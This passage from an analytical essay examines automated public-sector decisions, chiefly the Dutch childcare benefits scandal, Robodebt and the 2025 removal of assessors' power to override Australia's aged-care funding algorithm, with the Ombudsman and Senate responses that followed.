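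The tax service could have corrected itself earlier. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards about 300 parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, the Dutch National Ombudsman reached the right conclusion. In August 2017 it also criticised the service's treatment of 232 of these families and recommended compensation.

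Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for information. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The committee also found institutional bias and cases in which the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

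A broader parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that those in power were "blind to people, blind to justice" and warned that the same thing could happen again, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). BTW Media reports that the inquiry traced the failure to all three branches of the state. Politicians had demanded tougher enforcement and passed laws that left little room for exceptions, agencies had treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts had upheld the harsh results.

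In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for the tax service's unlawful use of nationality data. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported a second fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of 270,000 people whom the service suspected of fraud, or less than €14 per person listed. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the money returns to the general budget that finances the tax service.

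Compensation has cost the state far more. Since December 2020 the government has offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and more to those who can show larger losses. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied, and the government had recognised more than half of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses.

### What a reviewer could have caught

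Australian officers who could insist on pay records before raising a debt, as in the earlier process, would have prevented many false debts. But the department could not then have handled nearly as many cases or expected the same savings. Dutch officials who could reduce a repayment demand to the share that lacked proof would have spared many families the worst of the damage, even if the model had selected those families unfairly.

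| Failure | Would a reviewer with authority have caught it? | What stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged income treated as proof of a debt | Often, by asking for pay records | Lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 |
| Recovery of a full year's benefit over a small gap in proof | Yes, if the law allowed a smaller demand | The Council of State's reversal, 2019 |
| Nationality used to select files | No, because one file does not reveal the pattern | The data protection authority's investigation, after the tax service says it had stopped the practice in 2018 |
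| Officials who misled Cabinet, the Ombudsman or parliament | No | Inquiries in 2020 and 2023 |

Authority also achieves little if the reviewer does not use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes Mr D, who had won a tribunal case about his protection visa application. Australia's Home Affairs department recorded a related decision without its full reasons, and in October 2023 the department's computer wrongly cancelled the temporary visa that let him work. His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff had all the information they needed to find the mistake, but they told him to apply again, then rejected two applications without checking whether the cancellation was lawful. His family had no income for more than two months before a third application succeeded.

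In both Robodebt and the Dutch affair, somebody had identified the main error by 2017. Carney, a tribunal member, had ruled against averaging, but he could decide only individual cases. Palmen, a staff lawyer, and the Dutch Ombudsman had recommended compensation, but they could only advise. The practices ended in the autumn of 2019, when the higher courts became involved. By then Robodebt had run for more than four years, and the Dutch tax service had been stopping families' benefits for much longer.

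### The limits of learning from failures

Governments order inquiries into disasters, so their findings are weak evidence of how often a safeguard works. Suppose appeals stop 95 of every 100 faulty systems within a year, and inquiries examine the other five. Every inquiry would find that appeals had failed, although appeals usually succeed.

Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was. The first Australian legal advice said that averaged debts "may not" be consistent with the legislation, and busy officials receive a lot of cautious advice. That might excuse some of the early decisions, but not hiding the advice from the Ombudsman two years later, when critics were raising the same objection in public.

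Inquiries also lack a comparison group. Robodebt removed officers from most cases, made recipients disprove their debts, relied on income averaging and greatly increased the number of cases, so an inquiry cannot attribute the harm to any one of these changes. The closest thing to a test was the manual version the department ran from July 2015, before the online system was ready. Officers handled those cases but still averaged the income of people who did not respond, which suggests that removing officers did less harm than the averaging rule they had to follow. A better test would compare decisions in a single programme before and after it changed what its reviewers were allowed to do.

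## A programme that removed the power to override: Australian aged care since 2025

Australia's home care for older people comes closest to such a comparison. Under the previous programme, people decided how much help each applicant received, and the government told assessors they would be able to overrule the software it was introducing. Support at Home replaced that programme on 1 November 2025, and the software's result became final. An assessor still interviews every applicant but can't override the result.

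The government withdrew the override just before Support at Home opened. Because the programme has never run with an override, it is not a clean test of removing one.

### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor visits or telephones the older person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels for continuing help at home, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025). A separate algorithm assigns a priority category.

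The health department has released internal papers on the change, including *Dot points on override* (2025), an email by Rachel Blackwood, the official who ran the assessment branch. The papers describe three steps in the funding algorithm. The first measures what the person can do. The second accounts for how well the person's needs are already met, for instance by a daughter who cooks the meals. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's case more complex than those of others with similar abilities and unmet needs. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps but omit the regression equations used in the third, which give each factor a numerical weight.

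An assessment delegate, who has the legal authority to approve care, then signs the decision. As with Australian job seekers' cancelled payments, a person handles every file but does not decide the main question.

The department says the algorithm follows fixed rules and is not artificial intelligence. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* argues that this distinction is irrelevant, but also that comparisons with Robodebt go too far, because an assessor still meets the person. The assessor can therefore notice unusual circumstances, but these affect the funding only if one of the tool's questions captures them.

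### How the override disappeared

Guidance from May 2025 had described an override. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended the result to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. She called the system the government introduced a betrayal of that intention.

The department gave a legal explanation. The Aged Care Act requires delegates to assign funding levels according to criteria in the Rules, as Blackwood noted in October 2025. Talking points for calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch went further and said that section 81-10 of the Rules defined each level so precisely that no one could recommend or approve a different one. The department said it had "clear legal guidance" for this, but it blacked out the legal advice when it released the papers.

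Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, found the ban on page 37 of a user guide for assessors. Section 81-10 does not mention overrides, and Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, complained that the committee he sits on, which scrutinises such rules, had seen nothing to suggest a ban. Both accounts can be right, because a rule that states exactly who belongs at each level rules out any other result, but a senator could easily read it without realising that assessors were about to lose a power they had been promised.

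The department told assessors about the change in version 8.1 of their manual, issued on 31 October 2025, the day before the change took effect. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of continuing home support. The override button stayed in the software, and the department planned to monitor its use and correct organisations that used it for anything else. HelloCare's claim that there had been no announcement is slightly too strong, but a day's notice left no time to object. It emerged at a later Senate hearing that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before making the change.

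### The case for consistency

The department argued that people with similar needs should receive similar funding. If assessors can change the result, a person's funding depends partly on which assessor they get. This concern is reasonable, given how often food inspectors in King County disagreed about the same kitchen. The department also said clinical judgement still mattered, because assessors use it to choose the tests and record the answers.

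Consistency is especially important when money is limited. Suppose a programme funds 50,000 people at an average of $20,000 each, and assessors give 5,000 of them an extra $8,000 each. The extra $40 million would have paid for 2,000 average packages, so other people must wait longer unless the government adds money.

But giving the same answer to everyone with the same needs is fair only if the answer is about right. An algorithm that underestimates the effects of dementia will treat everyone with dementia equally badly. The questions and answers prepared for the launch included how anyone would know that the algorithm was correct once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement over the result. The answer cited data from more than 22,000 assessments and promised regular monitoring.

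Those data came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed them for the department, and its report is among the papers released with Blackwood's email. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It did not review the algorithm, and it said that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its scope. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before using it to determine anyone's funding.

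The trial collected little data on some kinds of need. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales with fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people for each scale, probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. They also seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Critics later said that the tool underestimates the needs of people with mental illness or cognitive problems. So little data could cause that fault, but it does not prove that the finished algorithm has it.

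The department has since said it used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. But it also emerged at the Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. Both statements can be true if the department collected answers with earlier versions and never tested the final version's results on real applicants.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* also argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. But errors in different directions can cancel out, so this does not show how inaccurate the final level is. Its more serious objection is that no study has examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Experts estimated how much support various sets of answers called for, so at best the algorithm reproduces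 their estimates.

### Who asked for a review, and who won

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the new count ends in early June, requests rose from about 14 a month to about 140.

Even so, few people ask. In 2024–25 there were 170 requests and more than 200,000 assessments, or fewer than one request per thousand assessments. If assessments continued at the same pace, the new figure is still less than one request per hundred.

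By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. It had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes add up to 541, so 65 finalised requests are missing from the breakdown. The success rate depends on which requests are counted:

| Requests counted | Number | Share varied or set aside |
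|---|---|---|
| Those in which the department affirmed or changed the decision | 224 | 59% |
| All with a reported outcome | 541 | 24% |
| All finalised | 606 | At least 22% |
| All received | 989 | At least 13% so far |

The 59% would fall to 46% if the department affirmed all 65 of the missing decisions, and rise to 68% if it changed them all. As with other appeals, none of these percentages is the error rate.

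Withdrawals were the largest group, at about 40% of the reported outcomes. Some people may have got what they wanted through a new assessment, and others may have been too ill or tired to continue. The totals also don't show why 102 requests had no standing. Some may have come after the 28 days, or from a relative who was not the person's registered supporter.

If section 81-10 binds the department's reviewers as it binds assessors, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but cannot reject a level that follows from correct answers. Someone whose answers were all accurate would then lose the review, even if the level was unsuitable. The 132 decisions changed on review would mostly reflect mistakes in the interview or new information about the person.

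This would also bias the evidence about who is at fault. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department attributes inappropriate results to the assessors. Some assessors surely enter wrong answers, but a review that can find only their mistakes will always seem to confirm that the algorithm is sound. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had missed the point. Assessors risk becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for a result they are forbidden to change.

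Before November, an assessor who overrode the tool would have had to give a reason. The department could have collected those reasons and looked for the kinds of cases in which assessors repeatedly disagreed with the algorithm. Now an assessor who is convinced that a result is wrong can affect it only through the answers entered into the tool. That may tempt some assessors to exaggerate a person's difficulties, which would be harder to detect than an override and would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the tool.

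### Complaints reach Parliament

Assessors could no longer change results, but they could still report what they saw. Assessors, families and advocacy groups raised hundreds of complaints and concerns. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, and Ageing Australia was looking for failures, so its examples can reveal a pattern but cannot show how common the problem is.

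Ryan asked in Parliament on 9 February 2026 whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The minister, Sam Rae, maintained that the tool worked as intended. Later, 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight.

In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) criticised the office for not examining the tool itself. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) made the same objection on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, which can destroy a person's ability to move and breathe within a few years. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care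 assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review, but it could not change anyone's funding.

The government made its first concrete concession on 3 June, when it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. Case-by-case review is bad at this kind of correction, which helps everyone with the diagnosis, including people who never complained. The pathway does not help people who are deteriorating just as quickly from other illnesses.

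The exception shows that the department had not found, before the launch, a recognisable minority of people whom the tool would fail. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, took the exception as proof that the tool had failed, saying "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." But a tool can fail such a minority and still suit most people.

On 2 July the Senate passed Ruston's bill, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, to restore the override (The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026)). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* explains that the bill would let assessors overrule the tool if they believed it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025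 could seek a backdated reassessment.

As Aged Care Insite describes it, the override could only increase the help a person receives. Like California's law on refusals of medical care, the bill treats too little help as a worse error than too much. The override would therefore raise spending or lengthen the queue, even if every correction were justified. As with an appeal, only people who ask for a reassessment would get one.

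The governing Labor Party voted against the bill. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae instead promised that the government would develop its own mechanism over the winter. The government then added an escalation pathway for complex cases, in which assessors can change the information entered into the tool but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and the appeal routes made clear.

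The television programme *Four Corners* broadcast an investigation of the tool on 17 August. The next day the Senate agreed to a motion calling on the government to abolish it and design a replacement with clinical experts (The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026)). The motion only expresses the Senate's opinion, and the government can ignore it. The bill would bind the department only if the House of Representatives also passes it. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking the bill there.

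### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026, after investigating for about six months. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the office found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell from the available information how answers produced results.

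The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, 17.1 on review and openness and 17.2 on independent auditing. Officials knew about recommendation 17.1. In an email about it on 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, one official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. A year later, the Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open.

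These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The official meant that someone with the formulas could trace how the algorithm reached a result, and the Ombudsman meant that outsiders did not have enough information to do so. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed it but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. Trying to reproduce one would be a good test of the publication, because if a claimant's adviser enters the same answers and gets a different level, either the adviser or the department has made a mistake that they can find.

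The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or determine how often they were wrong. MND Australia's request in April has therefore been only partly met. The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration would stand even if the algorithm were right in 99% of cases, because no one could correct the results in the other 1%.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision. The department "noted" this, a response that commits it to nothing, and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The options differ in who could change a result and when:

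| Option | Who could change the funding level | When | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation pathway | No one directly, though assessors can revise the answers | Complex cases | Announced |
| Senate's bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has underestimated need or priority | Passed by the Senate but not law |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
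| Government's review route | Not yet clear | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review may answer the question the Ombudsman left open if the reviewers compare the tool's results with independent clinical assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* lists the programme only as a possible audit subject.

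### Speed, reach and remedy

Institutions noticed the problem much faster than they had noticed Robodebt. A member of Parliament raised it within about three months, the Ombudsman was investigating within six, and the Senate voted to restore the override after eight. Unlike with Robodebt, the Ombudsman did not accept the department's account of its system. One likely reason for the speed is that a trained person was present at each assessment and could tell others when the result made no sense. If so, an agency that removed its assessors altogether could not count on the same early warning.

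Correcting the decisions has taken longer. If the review route opens in January 2027 as planned, it will do so 14 months after assessors lost the override. That is a long time for a frail person to go without enough help, and some will die before the review route opens. Someone who needed two more visits a week in December 2025 cannot use them in 2027, even if the government backdates the money. An assessor with the power to override could have changed the level of support before it took effect.

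The remedies have also reached few people. The department is known to have changed 132 decisions by early June, in a programme that probably assessed more than 100,000 people in that time. Nobody knows how many of the others received too little. If the algorithm was wrong about 200 of all the people assessed, reviews corrected most of the errors, but if it was wrong about 5% of them, reviews corrected fewer than 3% of the errors.

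Some people also found help outside the formal system. *Senate Acts to Restore Human Oversight in Aged Care Assessments*, a media release by the opposition MP Phil Thompson, describes Merv Pether of Townsville, who was assessed as entitled to a high level of care but received only 60% of it. He got the full amount after Thompson demanded a review, but few older people have an MP who takes up their case.

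### Separating the algorithm from the budget

Thompson presents Pether's case alongside the Senate's vote, but an override would not have helped him, because the assessment had already recognised his needs. The government was not paying for all the care it had approved. Much of the anger at the tool may likewise be about a shortage of money.

That shortage predates the new rules. The petition against algorithm-only assessments cites a *Four Corners* finding that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already approved. Parliament of Australia's *Concluding comments*, from an earlier Senate inquiry, called it unacceptable that people were dying while they waited. In October 2025, the last month before the change, about 113,000 people were still waiting to be assessed. Deaths and delays since then are evidence about the effect of removing the override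 only if they exceed what the old system would have produced.

The new levels make comparison harder still. The petition author's partner, who has a brain tumour, went from level 3 of four to level 3 of eight, which provides far less support. The algorithm may have underestimated the partner's needs, or the government may have attached less money to the level that fits those needs. An assessor with the power to override the algorithm could have corrected the first problem but not the second.

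The surge in review requests has several possible causes too. Support at Home introduced new fees as well as new levels, and people had heard in the news for months that the tool might be wrong. Some would have asked for a review even if an assessor had chosen their level.

The department could separate these causes without changing anyone's funding. In a random sample of cases, assessors would record the level they considered appropriate before seeing the algorithm's result, and a second clinician would assess the same person independently. If both clinicians usually chose a higher level than the algorithm, the algorithm would probably be underestimating need. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm, the department's case for consistency would be much stronger.
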